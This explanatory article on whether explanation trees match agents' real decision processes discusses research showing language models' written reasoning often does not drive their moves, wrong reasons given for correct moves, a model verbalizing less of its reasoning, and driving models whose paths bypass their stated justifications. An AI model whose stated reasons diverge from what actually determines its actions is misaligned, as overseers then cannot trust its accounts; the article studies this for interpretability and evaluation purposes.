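| Left has an average value of −0.733 | Total value divided by visits, −265.91 ÷ 363 | Correct, if the tree has the same total and visits |
| Going down has a risk of 34.1% | The risk recorded for going down from state 6 | Wrong here or in the list, which has 78.4% |
| Right was riskier than left | The recorded risks of both | True by only 1.6 points, if the list is right |
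| Left had the highest value of all actions | The values of all four actions | Unconfirmed, because up is missing |

Software could run both checks before anyone sees the answer. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for explanations based on simulations. It traces every claim to the simulator's mechanisms and outputs, and revises the explanation if a claim lacks support. For numbers, it would be safer still to have the language model write only a reference, such as "risk of going down from state 6", and let ordinary code insert the value. This would prevent the model from miscopying the number, though it could still choose the wrong reference.

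Even an answer that passed both checks could give the wrong reason. According to the sample answer, the agent chose left because left had the highest average value. Many MCTS agents play the most visited action instead, and the answer includes a visit count only for left. Checking this claim means looking up the decision rule in the agent's code and applying it to all four actions. The claim about risk is harder to check. A risk of falling may already have lowered an action's average value, in which case the answer counts the same reason twice. If the planner's values ignore that risk, the risk figures could be accurate without having affected the choice.

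## Does a tree drawn from a language model's reasoning show how it chose?

An engineer can check a statement about an MCTS planner's decision against the tree that the planner recorded. A language model that picks a move by itself leaves only the text it wrote before answering, and a second model builds a trace tree by interpreting that text. The tree may therefore be wrong because the second model misread the text or because the text doesn't reflect how the first model chose its move.

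Chen and colleagues tested both in the board game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. A piece can go on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four. Chess and Go appear often in language models' training data, so a model might repeat good moves from that data instead of planning them. This is less likely in four-in-a-row.

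The tournament had 27 entrants, a few of which were the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Fourteen entrants showed their full reasoning, producing 9,696 reasoning texts, one per turn.

### From text to tree

Suppose a model writes, "(2,4) looks good, though they could answer at (1,3) or (2,2). I could also play (0,3)." Each pair gives a row and a column, counted from zero. The trace tree for this text has two branches at the root, (2,4) and (0,3). The two replies are below (2,4), and nothing is below (0,3).

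GPT-5 drew the trees. It was instructed to include every first move proposed in the text, even one dropped at once, and to place each reply under the move it answered. It had to ignore vague phrases such as "left side", and it could copy a reply from one branch to another only if the reply was repeated in the text. Chen and colleagues wrote a first version of these instructions, and a program then revised them to make the trees more like a set that people had drawn by hand.

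A simple search for coordinates can't identify the moves a model considers, because models also name squares when they describe the board, as in "White has a piece at (1,3)". A rule-based program found 18.1 squares per text, while a human annotator counted only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

### Is the tree true to the text?

To find out, an annotator drew trees by hand for 140 further texts, ten from each entrant. Chen and colleagues compared each pair of trees with the formula

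similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (nodes in the larger tree).

If the hand-drawn tree has eight nodes and GPT-5 misses one, the similarity is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. GPT-5's trees scored 0.956. They had the right maximum depth for 98.6% of the texts and matched the hand-drawn tree exactly for 75.0%. Where they didn't match, the median difference was one node.

The errors grew with depth. GPT-5 found 97.3% of the annotator's nodes at the first level and 83.7% at the fourth. It also added about as many wrong nodes as it missed, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

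With only one annotator, nobody can tell how closely two people would have agreed. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives some idea from a related task, in which annotators labelled the links between reasoning steps as inference, observation, repetition and so on. A small language model matched the annotators' combined verdict on 85.3% of 95 links, while one of the paper's authors and an outside annotator matched each other on 84.2%. Using a model as the extractor therefore needn't be a serious problem, at least for short texts. The study excluded long texts because they cost too much to annotate, and GPT-5's largest errors came in the longest texts.

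The hand-drawn trees are also very shallow. Of their 1,150 nodes, 800 are first moves, 186 are replies by the opponent and 164 lie deeper. A typical trace tree is closer to a short list of first moves, a few of them with continuations, than to the search tree of a game program.

### Four rules for choosing from a tree

It is harder to tell whether the text reflects how the model chose, because the choice happens inside the model. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues wrote down four rules a player could use to choose a move and checked which one best predicted the language models' moves.

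All four rules use the same function, *h*(*s*), which scores a position *s* without looking ahead. It counts the model's pairs, threes and fours that can still become a complete line, subtracts the opponent's, and adds a bonus for pieces near the centre. Each feature has a weight, which the researchers fitted to the moves. Another factor, *C*, changes how much threats count when they belong to the player about to move.

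The rules differ in how they give each first move a value, *V*:

- The full-tree rule is minimax on the trace tree, with *h*(*s*) as the leaf value.
- The myopic rule uses *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) for the position straight after each first move and ignores everything below it.
- The discounted rule mixes the two. At a leaf, *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*). Elsewhere, *V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) × *h*(*s*) + γ × (the highest or lowest value among the next positions, as in minimax), where γ is between 0 and 1.
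- The no-tree rule gives every legal move the value *h*(*s*), whether or not the text mentions it.

Each rule then turns its values into probabilities:

P(move *i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ).

Suppose the text describes two moves. Move A looks worth 3 now but −2 after the opponent's reply. Move B looks worth 2 now and 1 after the reply. The myopic rule compares 3 with 2 and gives A a probability of 0.73. The full-tree rule compares −2 with 1 and gives A a probability of 0.05. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 3 − 5γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so the preference switches from A to B as γ rises past 0.25. If there is a third legal move worth 2.5 that is missing from the text, the no-tree rule still includes it, which lowers A's probability from 0.73 to 0.51.

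The researchers scored each rule by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the language model played, so a lower score is better. If the model plays A, the myopic rule scores 0.31 and the full-tree rule 3.05. Over thousands of turns, the rule closest to how the model really chooses should get the lowest average score.

### The myopic rule predicts best

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all thirteen of the fourteen entrants that had enough usable turns for this test. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. When the researchers fitted γ to the data, it came out near zero for every entrant, which makes the discounted rule nearly identical to the myopic one. In earlier research on people playing the same game, tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

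The models also wrote down little look-ahead. Their average maximum depth was 1.78 moves (range 1.00 to 3.48), while the earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead. The two figures aren't quite comparable, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they counted the models' depth from text, whereas the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves.

Entrants with larger trees won more games, seemingly because they considered more first moves. In a regression on breadth and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (*p* = 0.0025) but depth did not (*p* = 0.82). The regression had only fourteen data points, and two were the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high effort. The high-effort version drew larger trees and won more, which Chen and colleagues treat as causal evidence that search helps. It is causal evidence that longer reasoning helps, but the model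 may have used the extra text to read the board correctly.

A player who follows the myopic rule still avoids a move that lets the opponent win next turn, because the function *h* subtracts the opponent's open threes. The entrants that gave the opponent's threats more weight won more often. But the myopic rule can't take into account a reply whose effect isn't already visible in the lines on the board.

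### Could the fit be misleading?

The features in *h* come from research on people. If they describe distant positions badly, the full-tree rule would do poorly even for a model that really searched. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 15 generic features, mostly counts of how many pieces each side has in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree and no-tree rules for all 13 entrants, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues describe these values as small. That is fair for 0.21 and 0.23 but hard to accept for 0.44, which is enough to make the discounted rule prefer B in the example with moves A and B.

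They also checked whether the fitting procedure could tell the two rules apart. They generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. For 12 of the 13 entrants, the rule that had generated the moves fitted them better, whichever rule it was. The exception had the least data, with 211 turns.

This check can't rule out that the models follow some third rule, and it puts minimax at a disadvantage because most first moves in the trace trees have no replies underneath. Suppose A and B both look worth 2 now, and the text examines a reply only to A, which lowers A's value to 1. The full-tree rule then gives B a probability of 0.73 and A 0.27, only because the text examined no reply to B. If language models write the most about the moves they favour, the full-tree rule will often predict the wrong move, even for a model whose choices take replies into account. The factor *C*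 can offset some of this, but the researchers fixed it at 1 in the check with generic features.

The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic rule for every entrant, and Chen and colleagues conclude that trace trees carry information about the choice. This comparison has a different problem, because the tree always contains the move played. GPT-5 read the final answer along with the reasoning, its instructions counted the chosen move as a node, and the researchers dropped any turn where that move was still missing. A random guess among 20 empty squares is right 5% of the time, but if a tree names two moves and one of them is sure to be the move played, a random guess between them is right half the time. This also helps explain why the myopic rule's advantage shrank for entrants that considered more moves. A fairer test of agreement would draw the tree from the reasoning alone and count a missing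 move as a failure.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The fits are correlations, and a model might choose the same move regardless of the reasoning it wrote. To test this, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three of the models and had them answer again.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every paragraph as describing the board, analysing a particular first move, comparing moves, or announcing the decision. It also listed the moves each paragraph simulates and how far ahead each one is. On 150 paragraphs that a person had also labelled, it agreed with the person on every announcement of a decision and found 98.2% of the simulated moves, nearly always at the same depth.

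The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, put the shortened text back in the place of the model's own reasoning, and had the model give a move at once, with no room to think again. They always deleted the announced decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat it. As a control, they made the same cuts to the largest branch about a move that the model had not chosen. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models:

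| Text deleted | Cuts to the chosen move's branch | Cuts to the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The announced decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that simulate only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

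Deleting only the announcement changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

The first row shows that the text affects the choice of move. Without the paragraphs about its chosen move, a model often plays a different one, and the control rules out the explanation that any large cut would have this effect. But models still played the original move in 40% to 68% of turns. Some of those moves were probably obvious from the board, such as blocking a line of three. Models may have repeated others because the opening paragraphs, where they scan the board for threats, were still there.

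The second row is the main evidence that look-ahead had little influence. With all the text about replies and later moves deleted from the chosen branch, the model still plays the same move at least 95% of the time. The choice also hardly ever changed in the control column, where the text was deleted from a rejected move's branch. One would expect that branch to contain the refutations that counted against the move, so if the model had relied on them, deleting them while leaving the move on the list should sometimes have led it to play that move.

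The small difference between the second and third rows is a weak test of deeper reasoning, because the third row restores only paragraphs that discuss nothing but the opponent's replies. A paragraph with a sentence like "if I play (2,4), they block at (1,3)" stays deleted because it covers both a first move and a reply. Anything three moves ahead also stays deleted.

A more serious gap is that the second row keeps paragraphs that mention only a first move, such as one that concludes "(2,4) is the strongest option". The model may have reached that conclusion by working through the replies it had just written, and deleting the replies afterwards leaves the conclusion in place. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can do without its look-ahead once it has written down a conclusion. To test whether the look-ahead shaped the conclusion, someone would have to change a reply, delete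 everything after it and let the model continue reasoning from there.

The fits help close this gap because they compare the tree with the move the whole process produced. If the written replies had regularly shaped the verdicts, γ should have been well above zero. The methods have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. Most likely, the deeper branches of these trace trees accurately transcribe text that did little to decide the move. They resemble the hospital robot's log at lunchtime, when a forgotten rule sent the robot south regardless of what the planner had computed. Anyone who displays such a tree as an explanation should present the first level as the likely grounds for the choice and the rest only as text the model wrote.

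Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the pattern. The networks may be unable to carry values back up a tree scattered over a long text. They may have learned to respond to striking threats instead of comparing final positions. Or they may have learned to ignore their predictions further ahead because those are less reliable, which would be sensible.

### Right moves with wrong reasons

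A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about the current board position. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* trained small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play noughts and crosses, and includes a few examples, meant as illustrations, in which the reasoning is wrong but the move is optimal. How much these examples show depends on how likely a good move was by chance, which can be calculated for this game.

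In the clearest case, X's single best move is the centre, which wins at once by completing the middle row. The model took the centre, but its text justified the move with a diagonal on which O already held a corner. A trace tree would show the right move with an impossible win beneath it.

In another text, the plan is for O to take the right-hand square of the middle row, which will make X block in the centre and let O force a win. The plan was false because X already had a piece in the centre. The study correctly counts O's move as optimal, but O had only two legal moves and X wins next turn after either of them, so the move is no sign of hidden skill. The same caution applies to another board in the study, where the model's text described two O pieces instead of one, because four of the six legal moves there were equally good.

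Such texts appear because training rewarded the models for making a legal move, choosing the best move and using the right format, but not for describing the board correctly. The study concludes that the text isn't enough to determine how the model chooses, and examines the model's internal activations instead.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a similar example from chess, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning on best moves produced reasoning that another language model rated 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. A judge that only reads the text can detect reasons that don't support the move, but it can't confirm that the model chose a move for the good reasons it gave. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this objection to judging faithfulness by eye.

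### Other tasks and newer models

Chen and colleagues studied one small game, four-in-a-row, and the models they could analyse date mostly from 2025. Two 2026 studies cover newer models and harder problems, but neither repeats the deletion experiment.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to turn reasoning into trees. The reasoning is about Go problems in which a player must find the one move that saves or kills a group of stones. Two Go experts checked 300 problems and agreed with 93% to 98% of the result. The main finding is that the size of the tree matters less than where the model puts its effort. Stronger models reached the correct move earlier and stayed with it longer. Bai and colleagues measure this with a score based equally on how little of the tree lies on wrong branches and how early the correct move appears. The score rises with accuracy, but this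 is partly built in, since a model that answers correctly will usually have written about the correct move.

Their figures don't clearly support the finding that depth is irrelevant. On the easiest problems, with no list of options to choose from, the four open models with the deepest trees solved 15.8% to 27.8%, while the three with the shallowest solved 2.4% to 13.3%. The deeper trees were mostly wider too, so depth may not be the cause. Still, Go problems often depend on the opponent's best reply, and a model that ignored replies altogether would struggle with them, so the myopic pattern may not hold there.

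In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on puzzles about actions and goals. Longer reasoning made the models better at working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. It helped little with questions about which states can ever be reached, which depend on all possible futures. The researchers also tested the models with an explicit search procedure that required them to keep files of states to explore, states visited and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could run this set-up scored no better overall than with ordinary reasoning, even though they wrote out a more complete search tree. This fits the four-in-a-row result but doesn't prove that the models ignored what they wrote.

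Huang and colleagues also compared models' stated judgements with their internal states. They trained a simple classifier to predict from those states whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. The internal states therefore contained some information about the answer that was missing from the stated judgements, but the models may not have used it.

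### When the model shows only a summary

The analysis of trees left out 13 of the 27 entrants in the four-in-a-row tournament, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers let users see at most a summary of the reasoning. A summary omits intermediate steps, so a tree drawn from it has a third possible source of error. If (0,3) is missing from the tree, the model may never have considered it, or the summary may have omitted it. A person who can see only the summary also can't delete a paragraph of the original reasoning and rerun the model.

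Bai and colleagues include closed models, but they study the summaries of these models' reasoning in their own right and don't treat them as complete records of the computation. Their best language model on the Go problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is closed. It solved 65% of the easiest problems without a list of options, but its trees were shallower than those of several much weaker models. Because the trees come from summaries, their shallowness doesn't show that the model looked less far ahead.

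Full access might not solve the problem for the newest systems. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, less branching reasoning than the other closed models they compared. They quote OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". If a model like this writes down one line of play and then follows it, the trace tree will have a single branch, whether or not the model silently considered alternatives.

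## How can interventions show whether a tree matches the computation?

A language model that considers alternatives without writing them down must still represent them somewhere in its network, and so must a game-playing network that produces no text. Researchers can test a tree for such an agent by changing something inside the agent and checking whether its action changes as the tree predicts. The same kind of test works for surrogate trees and for planners with an explicit search.

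### A procedure for testing a tree

1. Choose something that matters according to the tree, and work out which action the agent should take if it changes.
2. Choose something that doesn't matter according to the tree. Here the tree predicts the same action as before.
3. Make each change separately, hold everything else still, and note what the agent does.
4. Make control changes of the same size at arbitrary places, to find out how often any disturbance of that size changes the action.
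5. Compare the results. The tree passes if the first change leads to the predicted action much more often than the controls do, and the second change has no effect.

The first change shows when a tree includes something the agent doesn't use, like the hospital engineer's clock, and the second shows when a tree leaves out something the agent uses.

A surrogate tree's branches depend only on the inputs, so changing the inputs is enough to test it. A fair control changes an equally large part of the input, such as a random patch of an image. If a tree also describes the steps between input and action, the test must change those steps too.

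### Editing the nodes of a search

In the invented strategy game, defending had leaf values of 0.70 and 0.55, saving had 0.54 and 0.80, and attacking had 0.90 and 0.40. The agent defended because minimax gives each action its lowest leaf value. The tree makes these predictions:

| Edit | Predicted action |
|---|---|
| Lower "defend, bottom lane" from 0.55 to 0.50 | Save, which is now ahead by 0.54 to 0.50 |
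| Lower "defend, top lane" from 0.70 to 0.65 | Defend, which is still worth 0.55 |
| Lower one of the six leaves, picked at random, by 0.05 | Save one time in six, otherwise defend |

The edit has to happen before the planner passes the values up the tree, because a later edit would change only the log. If the agent still defends after the first edit, something other than this comparison determines its action, such as a forgotten rule later in the program.

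An agent using Monte Carlo tree search plays the most visited action, so raising an action's mean value after the search wouldn't change the choice. The tester has to change an evaluation during the search, let the planner continue, and compare the result with an unedited run that uses the same random numbers.

### Swapping activations inside a network

A neural network has no labelled entry for "eight people to the north", so researchers first have to propose which of its internal numbers, called activations, represent this. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy those activations from the source run into the base run. They then make the matching swap in the tree and compare the tree's output with the network's.

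If the outputs match for every swap, the tree is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a part of the tree has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure partial success with interchange intervention accuracy. For *n* inputs,

accuracy = (1/*n*²) × (number of pairs of base *b* and source *s* for which the tree and the network give the same output after the swap).

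Suppose a neural network replaces the hospital robot's planner. The proposed tree compares −(60 + 10 × people to the north) with −(90 + 10 × people to the south). The engineer has three trips. Trip A has eight people to the north and one to the south, trip B has nobody in either corridor, and trip C has five to the north and four to the south. The tree and the network both send the robot south on A and north on B and C, so their agreement is 100%.

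In fact, the network ignores the south corridor and goes south whenever there are more than six people to the north. Here is what happens when the engineer swaps the count for the north corridor, with the tree's action first and the network's second:

| Base trip | North count from A (8) | North count from B (0) | North count from C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | south, south | north, north | south, north |
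| B | south, south | north, north | south, north |
| C | south, south | north, north | north, north |

The outputs match in seven of nine swaps, so the accuracy is 78%. Three of the nine swaps copy a trip's count into the same trip, so their outputs must match if the tree already agrees with the network. Without those three, the accuracy is four out of six, or 67%.

An ordinary trip with five people to the north and one to the south would also have shown that this tree doesn't match the computation. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a mismatch that no ordinary input could reveal. A tiny network should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It computes two internal numbers, each meant to represent one input, and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. When both inputs are true, the numbers are 0.50 and 0.55. When only the first is true, they are 0.45 and 0.05. The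 network is right on all four possible inputs.

If we copy the first number from the second case into the first case, the output should still be "true", because the first input was true both times. But 0.45 + 0.55 is exactly 1, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

Geiger and colleagues consider the simpler model a faithful interpretation of the network if it gets a perfect score. They add that complex networks rarely reach one, and that researchers usually test a random sample of pairs because there are too many to test them all. A concept may be spread across many activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the measure to these cases by swapping combinations of activations instead of single ones.

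### Reading plans out of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well without a search program or an explicit model of the game. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

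Bush and colleagues proposed that these numbers encode two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They looked for these facts with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. A probe that reads a single square has only 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a plan by itself. Baseline probes read the board instead of the activations.

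The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls both when a probe misses a true case and when it raises a false alarm. Averaging the published scores for the five answers keeps "never", the right answer for most squares, from dominating:

| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second-layer activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
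| Second-layer activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The network stores information about future moves that a probe can't get from the nearby squares. The baselines are weak, though, because a patch of nine squares often doesn't include the target. The scores also don't show whether the agent uses the information.

### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations in levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

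They used 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did. The table shows the success rates:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

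Random vectors, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels, presumably because there are only two routes and disturbing the short one can be enough to make the agent take the other. Their success rate also varied between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The best evidence is in the third layer, where the probe vectors redirected the box in 80.6% of levels and random ones hardly ever did.

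In another set of 200 levels, the agent always fails because it immediately pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it needs to enter. Edits that marked the entrance as a square to step onto, or marked the box for a push out of the way, let the agent solve such levels. These successes are harder to attribute to mere disruption. In the second layer, however, marking the box's push was no better than adding random vectors.

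Changes to the level itself gave similar results. If the agent searches, it should need more time to deal with a longer corridor. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move, which gives the network time to compute. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but needed three waiting steps to do so with the longest. In five further examples, a new wall blocked a planned route, and the agent formed another plan each time. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples. A tree showing a fresh and complete search at every step would have predicted the switch in all five.

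### The right moves in a tree of the wrong shape

A forward search tree starts from the current board and branches into possible pushes. The Sokoban network seems to work differently. Bush and colleagues decoded its plans several times per move and saw routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, which they describe as resembling parallel bidirectional search. Their evidence for this search method is mainly selected examples, so it is weaker than their evidence that the plans affect behaviour.

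The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supports the description with evidence from the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. It found that individual channels store planned moves. A channel is one of the 32 numbers stored for each square, taken across the whole board. Fixed patterns of weights extend a route a few squares at a time from both ends. Walls put negative values into the channels, and the same weights carry these values back along the route and erase it. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

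Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels by deleting the information stored in them from earlier steps. Deleting this memory from 59 channels that hold routes cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Deleting it from the 37 other channels cut the rate by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also deleted the memory of 37 randomly chosen route channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3%.

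Suppose a box can reach its target in six pushes or ten. Sokoban deducts 0.1 points per step, so a forward tree would give the routes penalties of 0.6 and 1.0, ignoring any walking, and attribute the agent's choice to the smaller penalty. The tree would predict the move correctly, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

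The forward tree could therefore have almost perfect agreement and even pass tests that block a route with a wall, but it would fail a test that slowed the growth of the shorter route without changing its length. A series of maps showing pieces of route as they grow and join would be more faithful. However, the steering experiments give good support to a diagram that shows only the finished route and claims only that this route guided the agent.

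### Driving models that react without giving the reason

Some driving models write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then output a path. They are a harder case because the part that computes the path also receives the camera image. Foutter and colleagues' definition of mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires the image to affect the path only through the written reasoning.

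In a preliminary study of 200 scenes, researchers compared a driving model before and after training that rewarded accurate paths. The path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They considered the mechanistic requirement impractical to train for directly, so they trained for behavioural faithfulness, measured as consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. Pinocchio, a second model trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked five links, such as whether the justification fits the scene description and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre.

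On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of cases after this training, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only on path accuracy and 27.7% before either kind of training. The average path error was 4.32, slightly higher than the 4.17 from accuracy training alone. Gemini also judged these results, so any systematic errors in its judgments affect both the training and the test.

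Another training method rewarded the model according to what happened when researchers swapped its reasoning for reasoning from other cases. Consistency was 43.9% with this method, almost the same as with training on accuracy alone. Consistency can't measure whether the reasoning affects the model's output, so this result doesn't show that the method failed to produce that effect.

Foutter and colleagues also intervened on the input, using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio adjusted its path appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%. Both responded and the reasoning accounted for the path in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo, an existing driving model. The researchers report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but if each scene counts once, the difference is between five scenes and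 three.

The gap between the first and last of those percentages is more informative. The path responded in about 21 scenes, and in about 16 of them the reasoning didn't account for it. Some of those paths may have suited the hazard by luck, but the pattern suggests that the image often influences the path without passing through the text. A trace tree drawn from the text would then omit the cause of the manoeuvre. Adding a harmless object of the same size would be a useful control, because the models had never been trained on generated images and might react to anything artificial.

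### What these tests can miss

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) follows probing with an intervention, as the Sokoban researchers did. Even a probe that helps to steer an agent may rely partly on the wrong activations. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change their agent's action by editing either the channels they had identified or the activations picked out by probes. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, and editing the activations picked out by probes worked only 20.7% of the time. They concluded that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, much as the engineer's tree used the clock. For box movements the gap was small (86.3% to 82.5%), so the criticism applies mostly to the probes for the agent's movements.

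Edits can also put a network into states that no input produces. Bush and colleagues found that steering worked less well when the added vectors were too strong, which they attribute to such states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to use only values that arise in the model itself, as swaps do. But swaps can still combine values that never occur together. In the tiny network, 0.45 and 0.55 both occur, but no input produces them together. It is debatable whether a failed prediction in such a state counts against an explanation of how the network normally works. A successful prediction is harder to dismiss if it specifies the action closely, because a damaged network is unlikely to solve a level by exactly the intended route.

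An edit with no effect is ambiguous too. If a network stores the number of people in two places, changing one copy may leave the action the same even though the action depends on that number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that restoring an activation restores the behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that the results hold for new examples. New examples are especially important when researchers have tried many locations in the network and kept the best, since that location may have scored well by chance.

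No finite set of tests can single out one tree. If 300 randomly chosen swaps all match, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, and the failures could be concentrated in the rare situations that cause accidents. Different trees can also pass the same tests. Suppose the planner in the invented strategy game gives 95% of the weight to an action's lowest leaf value and 5% to its highest, instead of using minimax. Defending is then worth 0.5575 and saving 0.553, so the agent still defends. It also responds to the two edits in the earlier table, and to lowering any one leaf by 0.05, as the minimax tree predicts.

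To tell the two planners apart, a tester needs an edit after which they would choose different actions, such as lowering "defend, top lane" from 0.70 to 0.58. A minimax planner would still defend, because the lowest value for defending is still 0.55. The other planner would now value defending at 0.5515 and save its money.

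## Can people read these trees and find the agent's mistakes?

People can misread a tree even if it matches the agent's computation exactly. Researchers test readers by asking them either to predict the agent's next action or to find a mistake in its reasoning. The prediction studies mostly use small decision trees, while the best-known mistake-finding studies use search trees with thousands of nodes. Readers doing well at one task is therefore weak evidence that they would do well at the other.

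### Predicting what a car will do

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, recruited 231 people online to predict how a simulated car would drive on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree with three levels of tests, which came from a collection of driving policies that people had written. Each participant saw the car's rules in one of four formats:

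- the decision tree itself
- a basic text, which software produced from the tree with a template
- a modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four formats contained the same rules and were faithful by construction, so any difference in the results comes from the presentation.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. The video ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others, although the car followed the same rules in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. For each clip, they picked the car's next moves from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence. After receiving the explanation, they answered the same four questions again.

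The study's score takes confidence into account:

score = Σ (confidence × result) after the explanation − Σ (confidence × result) before it.

Confidence runs from 0.2 to 1, and the result is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone starts with two right answers and two wrong ones, all with a confidence of 0.6, for a total of 0. With the explanation, the same person gets three right with a confidence of 0.8 each and one wrong with a confidence of 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. The score is the difference between the two totals, 2.0 on a scale from −8 to 8.

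People did best with the tree. They got about 1.26 more of the four questions right with it than with the modified text, and 1.14 more than with the basic text. Compared with the modified text, their scores were 2.52 points higher with the tree and 1.41 points higher with the program.

These are large differences for such a short test. However, every group had an explanation and saw the same clips twice, so the study can compare the formats but can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of a second look. The tree also had only seven tests and eight leaves, and people might not do as well with the drone study's trees, which have about 1,800 tests.

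Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues had already described this experiment in a 2022 preprint, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. Both papers have 231 participants and the same estimates to three decimal places, so they are a single piece of evidence.

### People preferred the text

Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree, even though they predicted the car's moves less accurately with the text. A company that chose between the two formats by asking users which seemed more useful would have picked the one that led to less accurate predictions. Earlier studies of verbal explanations relied on such ratings.

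Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude in their summary that people found text more usable than trees, but only the usefulness rating of the modified text supports this. People rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and the paper reports no significant difference among those three. The format had no significant effect on trust. People who had watched the crash had a worse attitude to the system, but they predicted its moves just as well.

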